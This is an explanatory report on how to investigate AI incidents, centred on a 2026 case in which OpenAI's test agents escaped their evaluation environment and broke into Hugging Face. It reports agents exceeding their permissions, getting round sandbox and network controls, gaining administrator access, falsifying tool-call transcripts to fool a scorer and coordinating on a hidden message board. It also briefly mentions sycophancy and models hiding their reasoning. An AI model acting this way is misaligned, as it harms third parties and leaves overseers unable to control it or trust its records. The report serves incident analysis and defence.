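# Finding the causes of AI incidents across organisations and borders

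## What an AI incident investigation has to establish

When an AI system has caused harm or come close to it, investigators have to establish which system acted, why it acted as it did, and which organisations could have prevented the incident. Investigators in aviation, medicine and heavy industry have done similar work for decades, and most of the methods researchers propose for AI come from those fields.

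Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, faced all of these questions at once in July 2026. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems and reached some internal datasets and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an autonomous AI agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model was responsible, who was running it or what the motive was. It had to decide whom to tell before it knew any of this. It reported the incident to law enforcement, advised users to replace their access tokens, and said it would contact anyone whose data turned out to be involved.

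### Three meanings of attribution

Reports on AI incidents use the word "attribution" in three senses. Attributing an incident to a system means identifying the model that acted and, if possible, the particular run. Attributing it to a cause means explaining why the system did what it did. Attributing it to an organisation means identifying who is accountable for the result. An investigator can establish one of these without having made any progress on the others.

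On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them excessively. It was clear which model was at fault and which company had released it, but not what had caused the behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that OpenAI itself could offer only the hypothesis that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have produced the flattery in combination.

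By 16 July Hugging Face knew how the intruder had got in and had closed the hole, but it could not identify the AI system or the organisation behind it. It considered two possibilities, a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed and an unrestricted model that anyone can download, but both were wrong. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with the models set to refuse fewer requests than usual.

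That established which company's models had acted but left most other questions open. Three days later Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for the company to explain how its models had got out of the test environment and come to attack another firm. OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test. In August two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days investigating on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents instead seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce the answers but expected the scorer to reject them. Hiding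 the answers better might stop an agent that is looking for them, but would probably do little about one that is trying to satisfy a scorer it has misunderstood.

Identifying whose models were involved does not settle who was responsible. OpenAI ran the test, but its agents also exploited a flaw in another vendor's software and weaknesses in how Hugging Face handled datasets, so an investigation has to establish how much each of these organisations could have prevented.

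### Incidents, near misses and control incidents

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. It counts harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, and property, communities or the environment. The harm must have happened; the OECD uses the term "hazard" for cases where it plausibly could but has not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, uses a broader definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes that definition, which requires only an "alleged harm or near harm" in which an AI system "is implicated".

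The two definitions also differ in how much someone must know before applying them. "Leads to" is a causal claim, so strictly speaking nobody can apply the OECD's definition until someone has traced the harm to the AI system. The database requires only an allegation, so its editors can add a case on the day a newspaper reports it. Laws that require companies to report incidents define them more narrowly, mostly in terms of severe harm.

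A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Older safety-critical industries collect near misses systematically because they reveal dangerous conditions before those conditions cause harm. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and they list the boundary between near miss and incident among the field's open problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example of what such a system might catch. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules of their environment. OpenAI reports no harm to outsiders from this. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise that the board existed or understand why it mattered, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within a week.

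There is also no settled way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and another begins, and how to treat a single failure that recurs. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI found that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. People maintaining an incident database could reasonably record this as one incident or as five.

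On 16 October 2026 three US agencies (the standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency) published voluntary guidance that defines a control incident without requiring harm. As the lawyer Frances Green summarises it in the National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By this standard the events of May already look like a control incident, although the OECD would call them a hazard at most.

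The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. An agent therefore counts as instructed if an attacker hid an instruction in a web page the agent read, which is called a prompt injection, or built a hidden trigger into the model beforehand. A log entry that shows an agent sending private files to an outside address looks the same whether or not the agent was instructed. Somebody has to find out why the agent sent the files before anybody can say whether this was a control incident, so the label is a poor test of whether to begin an investigation. Hugging Face could not have applied it on 16 July because it supposed that an attacker was behind the agents, which would have made their actions instructed.

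Even with the cause largely known, it is hard to say whether the agents acted on instructions. OpenAI had told them to break into a given target program as a test, but nobody had told them to attack a real company. One agent noted this difference in its reasoning and paused, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It is unclear whether that message counts as an instruction. The agent that sent it is not the operator, and "adversarial source" seems an odd description of another copy of much the same model. It probably makes more sense to treat the agents as a group and ask whether anyone outside the group gave the order. Answering that requires evidence that the messages came from the agents and not from an outsider who had found their message board.

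### Causes, contributing factors and the but-for test

The basic test of whether a factor caused an incident is whether the incident would still have happened without that one factor. This is called the but-for test. In *Causal Analysis*, a chapter of a book on incident reporting, Johnson states it formally: A is a necessary causal factor of B if and only if B would not have occurred had A not occurred.

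A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident possible or more likely but was not enough to produce it. One candidate is the assignment of unsolved ExploitGym tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. This is strong evidence that being given an unsolved task made agents more likely to use the board, but it was fairly clearly not enough on its own. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the board. If the runs were spread evenly across the tasks, several thousand agents must have faced one of the 198, and most of them never used the board.

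A root cause is a factor whose correction should prevent recurrence, and an incident may have several. Unlike a but-for cause, it concerns future events as well as the one under study. For example, OpenAI's agents had been misusing an internal service that supplies software packages. In early July the security team closed one known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness and had set up a new board. The earlier weakness may well have been a but-for cause of what the agents did through it, but it was not a root cause of the wider problem, because the problem came back after the team closed it.

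Substitutes of this kind also complicate the test. If the agents would have found a third way in, the intrusion would have happened anyway, and a careless reader of the test would conclude that a weakness they actually used was not a cause. Johnson's definition avoids this because it covers only the particular event as it happened. Other failures could have had the same consequences, but they did not occur in this instance, so the investigator sets them aside until considering prevention.

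The test does not rank the causes that pass it. Johnson gives the example of an accident at Allentown, which either proper excavation or excess flow valves might have prevented, and asks whether the poor excavation or the lack of valves was the "true" primary cause. The question has no good answer, yet some regulators require one on their forms. This can push investigators to choose from a list when the interesting finding is how the failures combined. A wrong choice can leave a hazard in place. London Underground managers regarded fires as inevitable in such an old system and trained staff to respond to them, while the debris that fed the fires kept building up until the King's Cross disaster.

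For AI agents, Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors lie in training and design, and contextual factors lie in the task, the tools and the information the agent received. The system and its context produce cognitive errors, which are failures in how the agent understood its situation or chose what to do. On 28 July, METR published questions for outside investigators under the heading of AI "propensities". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the first questions cover the conduct itself, including whether the agent deceived anyone and whether it might have gone further in other circumstances. The next questions cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

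The evidence about Hugging Face is limited on that last layer. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced it. The company says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the incidents from training, which were outside their scope.

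### Why AI failures are hard to investigate

A conventional program given the same input in the same state will usually fail the same way twice. A language model normally draws each word from a range of probable ones, so identical runs diverge, and small differences add up over a task of many hours. Two of the agents in the July test had the same task. One opened the message board to ask for help, and the other found the board some ten hours later and went on to direct the work of hundreds of agents. Their situations differed slightly, because the board was already in use when the second agent found it. An investigator therefore has to recreate an agent's surroundings as well as its instructions, and then repeat the run many times, because one harmless repetition proves little. An investigator also can't infer what one agent did from what most agents did. Over 90% of the agents active on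 the board at the height of the attack joined in, but readers of the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* picked out one that judged the plan malicious and refused.

The behaviour also comes mostly from training, where there is no written rule to inspect. No written instruction explained GPT-4o's flattery, for example. By contrast, when xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, the company traced this to a change it could read in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) says more generally that established frameworks for responding to computer incidents do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for a decision nobody can observe.

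An investigation has to establish why a model acted as it did, because the same act can need different fixes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers a model that has taken a destructive action. If the model was confused, perhaps only trying to make a service respond faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it was deliberately subverting its developer, it will find a way round the filter.

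Finally, no one party holds all the evidence. The developer has the training records and the model. In a commercial deployment, the deployer may hold the instructions and the users' conversations, the cloud provider the network records, an outside evaluator the test environment, and the victim the traces of damage. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. In July, OpenAI was both developer and evaluator, but the evidence was still divided. Hugging Face had the log of the attack, while OpenAI had the transcripts, which record each agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, and only after an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Ezell and colleagues argue that public databases cannot supply the missing evidence, because voluntary reports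 usually omit sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

### Learning and blame

People investigate incidents to stop them from recurring and to establish who was at fault. These purposes require some of the same facts, but preventing a recurrence also requires identifying every condition that anybody could change, including those for which nobody is culpable, such as a software flaw the vendor didn't know about. Assigning blame mainly requires establishing what a particular party ought to have done. Johnson mentions medical incidents in which investigators often name poor training as the root cause, when staff were working long hours with badly designed equipment. Attributing such incidents to the staff leaves the equipment unchanged.

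The purposes also conflict over how much to disclose. People at OpenAI had seen the message board in late May. That is among the most useful facts another developer could learn from the case, since it suggests checking whether such observations reach the people who handle security. It is also the kind of fact a claimant's lawyer would look for. The US agencies recommend sharing timelines and transcripts with affected parties, and lessons with the wider industry. Green notes that their guidance does not address legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court, and suggests that companies structure investigations under counsel's direction, where appropriate, to preserve it. Both recommendations are sensible, but a company that follows both will have to decide, for each document, whether to share it or protect its privilege.

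Investigators should not disregard blame altogether, because the prospect of answering for harm is one reason companies spend money on preventing it. A company that investigates itself may also pass over the causes that embarrass it most, even if its inquiry blames no one. Johnson observes that investigators very rarely examine the part regulators played in an incident, and that the exceptions typically come from investigators who are independent of the regulator and of every organisation involved. OpenAI's August account gives some detail about training and the agents' conduct, but it is brief on why the warning of late May went no further. The company describes its review of that question as still under way.

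## Preserving the evidence and identifying the AI system involved

Evidence about an AI incident can disappear within hours, sometimes because of the steps people take to stop it. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down containers (isolated environments for running programs) that agents had created, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up. The company also wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised. This was reasonable because the agents had gained control of parts of its research systems, but any of the wiped machines might have held evidence.

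The agents had also left files in an account on an outside storage service. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that it removed these files from public view and preserved them. They included credentials for Hugging Face, which were the first link between OpenAI's problem and the intrusion that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier. If the responders had deleted the files instead of preserving them, this link would have taken longer to find.

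### What to secure first

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives a longer list that includes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour) and the contents of the machine's memory. It recommends collecting the most volatile evidence within reach first. The table below roughly follows that order.

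| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who usually holds it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run environment: memory, containers, virtual machines | What the agent could reach and what it changed | Whoever runs the agent, or their cloud provider | Within minutes or hours, when the run ends or somebody restarts the machine |
| Activity logs: prompts, reasoning, tool calls, outputs | What the agent did and the reasons it gave | Developer or deployer | When the retention period ends, or when an agent tampers with them |
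| Tool information: permissions, descriptions, each tool's own logs | Whether the fault lay in a tool or in the agent's use of it | Deployer or the tool's provider | When the provider changes the tool or old log entries expire |
| Version numbers and configuration: model version, system prompt, surrounding code | Which system acted, and in what state | Developer, and the deployer for its own settings | At the next update, which the developer may not announce |
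| Model weights | Whether the same model would do the same thing again | Developer | When the developer deletes or overwrites that version |
| Training data and records | Why the model tends to act as it did | Developer | Slowly, through routine deletion |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun show what each party can do with its share of this evidence, using an imaginary financial firm whose AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, logs and tool records, so it can replay the conversations, but it can't inspect the model. The model's supplier can check whether somebody poisoned the training data. Unless the firm or the supplier cooperates, a regulator that arrives later sees only the assistant's outputs, so its conclusions will be weaker.

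Activity logs are the most important evidence for explaining an agent's conduct, and they are much more useful when they include its reasoning. Without the reasoning, Hugging Face concluded that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues had the reasoning and could give a fuller account. They used an AI model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

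Information about an agent's tools can explain behaviour that looks like a fault in the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that normally looks up a client's past orders before offering advice. If the order system limits how many requests it accepts, the agent will sometimes have to give generic advice. Someone who read only the conversation might blame the model rather than the order system's limit.

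When agents share a credential, a tool's request log shows that one of them made each request but not, by itself, which one. Until early July, many research workloads used the same credential to reach OpenAI's internal package service. Giving every run its own credential would probably have saved a lot of later work.

Investigators can easily neglect version numbers, but a developer can change a model without changing the product name, so an investigator who repeats a test a week later may be testing a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this among the field's unsolved problems, because outsiders have no reliable way to verify which version produced a given output. Even the developer's own list of versions may be incomplete. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved. Six days later, the company found and shut down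 another checkpoint (a version saved during training) from the same family.

OpenAI kept the weights of the model that had done most of the work, but encrypted them and restricted access. This preserves the evidence and prevents further harm, but it also stopped Wijk and colleagues from questioning the model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The weights are of limited use to an investigation unless someone can eventually run the model safely.

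### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection

Network addresses were of limited help in tracing the agents, because the agents reached Hugging Face through other people's systems, mainly a sandbox that a customer had rented from a cloud provider. An address in Hugging Face's logs could therefore lead to one of those systems rather than to OpenAI.

The relay was the best source of evidence. While Hugging Face was stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which it matched against its own server logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the resulting technical timeline at length. Much of the material was encrypted, and Hugging Face reports that commercial AI models refused to analyse it because their safeguards could not distinguish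 an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines.

None of this identified the model. A list of commands does not normally include the name of the system that issued them, and many systems could have issued the same ones. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was affected. Neither company realised for three more days that they were investigating the same agents.

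On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving accounts and permissions on its package service. Responders traced this to a run of ExploitGym, and nothing at that point suggested a link with Hugging Face. They then examined a file the agents had placed on the outside storage service, which led them to a storage account and the credentials inside it. On 20 July they told Hugging Face about the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response, and that the storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service had come up in its investigation.

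These matches differ in strength. The agents had found the password for the storage account in a public archive, so other people could have found it too. The files in the account were also publicly accessible, so an unrelated intruder who came across the account could have taken the Hugging Face credentials. The credentials and the account together are therefore little more than one piece of evidence. The network name is largely separate evidence. An unrelated intruder would have had little reason to involve OpenAI's internal package service in an attack on Hugging Face, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three matches together.

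OpenAI said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The alert did come from inside OpenAI, but the company did not establish the link to Hugging Face from its own records alone. The two companies might have made the connection on 17 July if they had exchanged lists of suspicious names and accounts, although OpenAI had no particular reason to suspect itself at that stage.

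The matches showed that the agents came from OpenAI's systems, but not which model had acted. OpenAI needed its own records of which model was running in each test to determine that. Wijk and colleagues attributed about 95% of the agents involved to the internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sells. They could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

Credentials can be especially misleading about which model was involved, because agents pass them on. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to give themselves administrator access. An investigator who assumed that the same key meant the same model would have blamed the wrong model.

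Timestamps provide a more specific test. If a developer's records show an agent sending a command and the victim's log shows the same command arriving a moment later, the match identifies an individual run. A single match may be a coincidence, and two organisations' clocks may differ by a few seconds or more, so it is better to compare a sequence of events and check that the intervals agree. The transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated these and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. The estimates were good enough for some comparisons. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruder on 13 July, and the transcripts also show the agents losing access at that point.

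Investigators usually cannot get this far without the developer's help. In a case involving a German-language wiki, outside researchers inferred a link to OpenAI that the company had not confirmed as of early September 2026. Such an inference may well be correct, but researchers who see only a system's outward behaviour can't check it against the records of individual runs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun find no standard procedure for developers to disclose those records. The lack of confirmation is also hard to interpret, since a company may not have looked, may have found nothing, or may have decided not to comment.

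### Why a transcript is not proof

Transcripts can contain false entries, even though they seem to be the best possible evidence because they record both what an agent did and why. In the July case, agents deliberately produced false entries in some of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%.

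The agents had found a way to interfere with the system that carried out their commands, so that the transcript recorded one command while the machine ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to ask the machine to print the word "REAL", but the recorded reply was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious experiments like this, and no case where an agent had used the technique to hide substantial work.

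The 7% figure comes from transcripts that OpenAI selected because the agents had used the message board or showed signs of taking part in the intrusion. The falsification technique had spread through that board, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often agents in general falsify records. The count of 96 is probably too low even for this group, because the AI model that searched the transcripts missed some known cases, including falsification by the agent that had founded the board. More careful falsification would also have been harder to detect. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and looser criteria gave estimates of around half.

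The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They showed little sign of trying to mislead human investigators, which is somewhat reassuring about their motives. But a false entry can mislead an investigator even if it was meant for the scorer.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues say that the transcripts they were given contained outputs that agents had altered. The two statements may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent rewrote a stored log. The log would then have accurately recorded a false output from the tool. Neither report explains the difference.

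Transcripts can also be incomplete. When a container reset, the agent's recent activity could vanish from the record, and most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some agents deliberately tried to trigger resets to erase what they had done, apparently without success. Resets also happened without any agent causing them, so a gap is poor evidence of whether an agent tried to erase its activity.

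Investigators should also be cautious about the recorded reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, and the model learned to hide the behaviour rather than give it up. By contrast, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents in July were often explicit about their plans and showed no interest in altering their reasoning. Their transcripts are therefore more informative than they might have been, but an investigator can't assume that a model with different training would be as open.

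Investigators also need to work out who wrote the messages between agents. Anyone with access to the board could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but by the end of that day only 429 of more than 60,000 messages were signed.

### Records the agent cannot alter

The best protection against a false transcript is a record kept by the system the agent contacted. An agent that falsifies its own tool calls can make an upload look like a harmless command, but the server that receives the upload will still log it, and an investigator can find the discrepancy by comparing the two records. This is one reason a victim's logs remain valuable even after the developer has handed over full transcripts.

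The receiving system's log is trustworthy only if the agent has not taken over that system. In July, agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines and, at various times, administrator rights on OpenAI's package service. OpenAI copied the contents of the message board on 20 July, after agents had regained those rights. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board by then, but they could not rule it out. It is safer to send each log entry immediately to separate storage that accepts new entries but does not let the sending machine change or delete old ones.

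Dehghantanha and Homayoun also recommend that investigators hash and sign the model's weights and training data if they hold them. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. An investigator who records the hash on the day of collection can later show that nobody has changed the file since. A hash does not reveal entries that were already false when the system recorded them, so the transcript with "SPOOFTEST" in it would pass the check.

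Comparing independent records can also show how much is missing. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This makes it very unlikely that outsiders wrote a large share of the messages, though an outsider could still have used an occasional message to give the agents orders.

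Sometimes a simple precaution is enough to preserve the evidence. When OpenAI took its compromised package service offline on 5 July, staff preserved the storage before rebuilding the service. This is presumably how the company later established that agents had first written a file there on 20 April, well before anyone noticed a problem.

### The cost of keeping more

That date also helps in judging how long a developer should keep its logs. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face 91 days after the first file. If it had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have lost the records of the message board's origins in May. A 90-day limit would have preserved those records, but the first file would have been deleted one day before OpenAI made the link. These periods are only illustrations, but they suggest that a limit of weeks is too short for behaviour that develops gradually across many training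 runs.

Storing the text is unlikely to be the main expense. Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. At about four characters a token, a ten-million-token transcript takes up some 40 megabytes, so 50,000 of them would fit into two terabytes, which is very little for a frontier developer. Copies of whole machines take up far more space, and so would the model's internal calculations, which developers rarely save.

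Reading the material costs more than keeping it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credit to analyse their 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or roughly $300 per transcript. AI models did most of the reading and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. A developer that keeps everything may still be able to examine only a small part of it closely.

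Privacy is probably the stronger reason not to keep everything. The July agents were working on test problems, so their transcripts contained no customers' conversations. But an agent that handles somebody's email or bank account will produce logs full of personal information. Ezell and colleagues mention browser history as one example of sensitive data that investigators may need. Logs of an intrusion can also contain working passwords. Hugging Face noted that one advantage of using its own machines was that none of the credentials in its logs left the company.

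A reasonable compromise is to keep full records of internal tests for a long time, since they involve few outsiders, and to keep customers' records for a shorter period unless an alert or complaint gives a reason to hold them. However, customers' records will be lost if nobody notices a problem before the shorter period ends. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping less sensitive details for longer, such as the model version, the time of each tool call and a hash of its contents. An investigator could then still match a run to a victim's log after the developer had deleted the conversation.

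### Stating how certain an identification is

Investigators should say how confident they are when they name a system, because other organisations may act on the claim. A numerical probability would be ideal, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard measuring uncertainty as an open problem for investigators who can't examine the model itself. A scale based on the type of evidence is more practical for now.

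| Level | Evidence required | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Unidentified | Nothing distinguishes one candidate system from others | 16 July: Hugging Face does not know which model was involved |
| Possible | Some evidence fits the system, but an unrelated party could easily have produced it | 20 July: the credentials found by OpenAI match those Hugging Face had replaced |
| Probable | At least two pieces of evidence with separate origins point to the same system, and no other explanation fits as well | Later on 20 July: the package service's network name also appears in Hugging Face's investigation |
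| Confirmed | The developer's records of particular runs match actions that the victim or another party recorded independently | By late August: transcripts show agents carrying out the attack and losing access when Hugging Face cut them off |

A developer's admission is hard to place on this scale. OpenAI had little reason to claim responsibility for an attack that its models had not carried out, so its statement of 21 July deserved considerable weight even before anyone outside the company had seen the transcripts. A denial deserves less weight, particularly if the company has not said which records it searched.

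Investigators should apply the scale separately to the organisation, the model and the individual run. By late August it was confirmed that the agents were OpenAI's and that two of its models had taken part. It was still unclear whether any other model had contributed, and the transcripts that would identify the runs behind some actions may no longer exist.

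## Reconstructing the chain of events

Investigators who know which system acted still have to work out how the incident happened. They usually begin with an event chain, a time-ordered account of events and conditions that links each one to what it made possible. A chain for the Hugging Face incident shows several points where someone at OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion. It also illustrates why some safety researchers distrust event chains.

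### How to draw the chain

Johnson's handbook on incident reporting describes two kinds of chart. The chapter *Causal Analysis* uses events-and-causal-factors charts, in which arrows join events and the conditions around them. The next chapter, *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, describes multilinear events sequencing, a method Ludwig Benner developed for accident investigators. Its charts give each actor a separate row and add a time scale. An investigator can combine the two kinds of chart as follows.

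1. State the harmful outcome precisely. "Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers and took internal data and credentials" is specific enough. "OpenAI lost control of its agents" has no date and assumes part of what the investigator is trying to find out.
2. Work backwards from the outcome, asking at each point what had to happen first.
3. Describe each event as one actor doing one thing at one time, and note the evidence for it. "On-call staff advised that the run need not stop" describes an event, while "on-call staff ignored an obvious warning" is a verdict.
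4. Place the events on the time scale, one row per actor, and check the order within each row. Then add the conditions that made particular events more likely.
5. Apply the but-for test to each pair of events, starting with the earliest. Draw an arrow if the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. If the causes shown for an event aren't enough to explain it, something is missing.

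Johnson demonstrates the fifth step with a fire aboard the cargo ship Nanticoke in July 1999. Fuel sprayed from a filter and ignited on a generator, which the chief engineer had inspected at 15:15 and found normal. The fire would have happened without his inspection, so no arrow links the two. The inspection only helps to show that the fire took hold after 15:15, and supporters of Benner's method would leave it off the final chart.

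An events-and-causal-factors chart has no time scale, so a reader may have to search dozens of boxes to learn what everyone was doing at a given moment. Benner's rows make this easy to see, but his method has no symbol for "either A or B". Investigators of the Nanticoke fire had two possible ignition sources for the fuel, so Johnson had to label the event vaguely to cover both.

Benner's original method also makes it hard to show things that did not happen, such as a missing safeguard or a warning nobody passed on. This is deliberate, to keep investigators focused on what did happen. It is a serious drawback in the Hugging Face case, where several of the most important facts are omissions. An events-and-causal-factors chart can include omissions as conditions.

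A later version of Benner's method drops conditions altogether, because he had found that investigators used them to bring in background they couldn't substantiate. He also argued that a condition is normally the result of some earlier action. His argument has some merit, since replacing the condition "Many research workloads shared one credential" with an event requires the investigator to ask who set up the credential and when. But OpenAI has not published the answer, and leaving out the shared credential until it does would make the chart worse. It seems better to keep conditions and require evidence for each one.

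### The chain from May to July

The table below arranges the main events in this way. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's two accounts of August 2026. The start dates of the two training runs come from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, as reported in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

| Actor | May | June | 4–7 July | 8–13 July | 16–20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
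| Agents | 8: an agent with an impossible task leaves a file in the package service. 12: another leaves a note for other agents. 26: agents reach the internet | 26: agents gain administrator access to the package service | 4: their activity overloads the service | 8: they reach the internet again and set up a new message board. 10: they share Hugging Face credentials. 11–13: they break into Hugging Face | 19: they gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster |
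| OpenAI research and other staff | 7: start a training run. Late May: a team sees the message board in use | 11: start training a "highly persistent" model | 7: resume hacking evaluations | Evaluations continue | |
| OpenAI security responders | | 27: trace an alert to an evaluation and let it continue | 5–6: take the service offline and rebuild it | | 19: trace another alert to an evaluation and begin stopping it. 20: find the link to Hugging Face |
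| Hugging Face | | | | 13: cuts off the intruder | 16: announces the intrusion |

The chain begins with two broken tasks. On 8 May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it had no access to. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed, but its attempt left a file there. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing database file left a note in the same service, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. By 13 May other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

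OpenAI doesn't say that the second of these agents had seen the first one's file, and agents had been able to write files there since at least 20 April. Any arrow from the first agent to the second should have a question mark until someone checks the transcripts.

On 26 May, agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. This event has no arrow to the July intrusion because, as far as anyone knows, the intrusion would have happened without it. Although the event looks like practice for July, it happened in an unrelated research workload, and OpenAI has found no evidence of a connection.

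The link between the message boards of May and July is also uncertain. OpenAI's rebuild of the package service had wiped the first board, so the July agents could not have read it during their evaluation. But the model behind most of them had trained while the board and the route to the internet were available, and Willison notes that it could benefit from messages earlier models had left. OpenAI thinks this training made agents more likely to improvise a board, which is plausible but can't be confirmed with a chart.

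The links after 7 July are much stronger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in evaluations that OpenAI had resumed that day. They reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board by the afternoon. On 10 July they posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials on it. On 11 July they began running commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines.

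The technical report has the rebuilt package service online early on 6 July, which would mean that the agents got past a completed repair. OpenAI's shorter account lists the rebuilt service under 8 July, which might suggest instead that the evaluations restarted before the repair was complete. The order matters because the two problems need different fixes.

### Where somebody could have broken the chain

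For each decision, the investigator should record what the people involved knew at the time, preferably before judging the decision. The next table does this as far as OpenAI's accounts allow.

| Date | Who could have acted | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–12 May | Staff preparing training tasks | Probably not that these tasks were impossible, which OpenAI says was unintended | Training continued |
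| Late May | An internal team | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Unclear, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in a hacking evaluation were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the internal network | Advised that the run need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Security responders and their leaders | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Rebuilt it and closed the known weakness |
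| 7 July | Whoever approved the restart | Presumably that the service had been rebuilt | Resumed the evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Anyone monitoring the evaluations | Probably nothing, because the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not cover these runs | Nothing until 19 July |

The alert of 27 June featured prominently in press coverage, including Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool had detected agents probing the internal network, and the responders traced this to an ExploitGym run. They therefore knew about the message board a week before the outage. They were the second group, after the team in late May, whose knowledge apparently did not reach the leaders who handled the outage.

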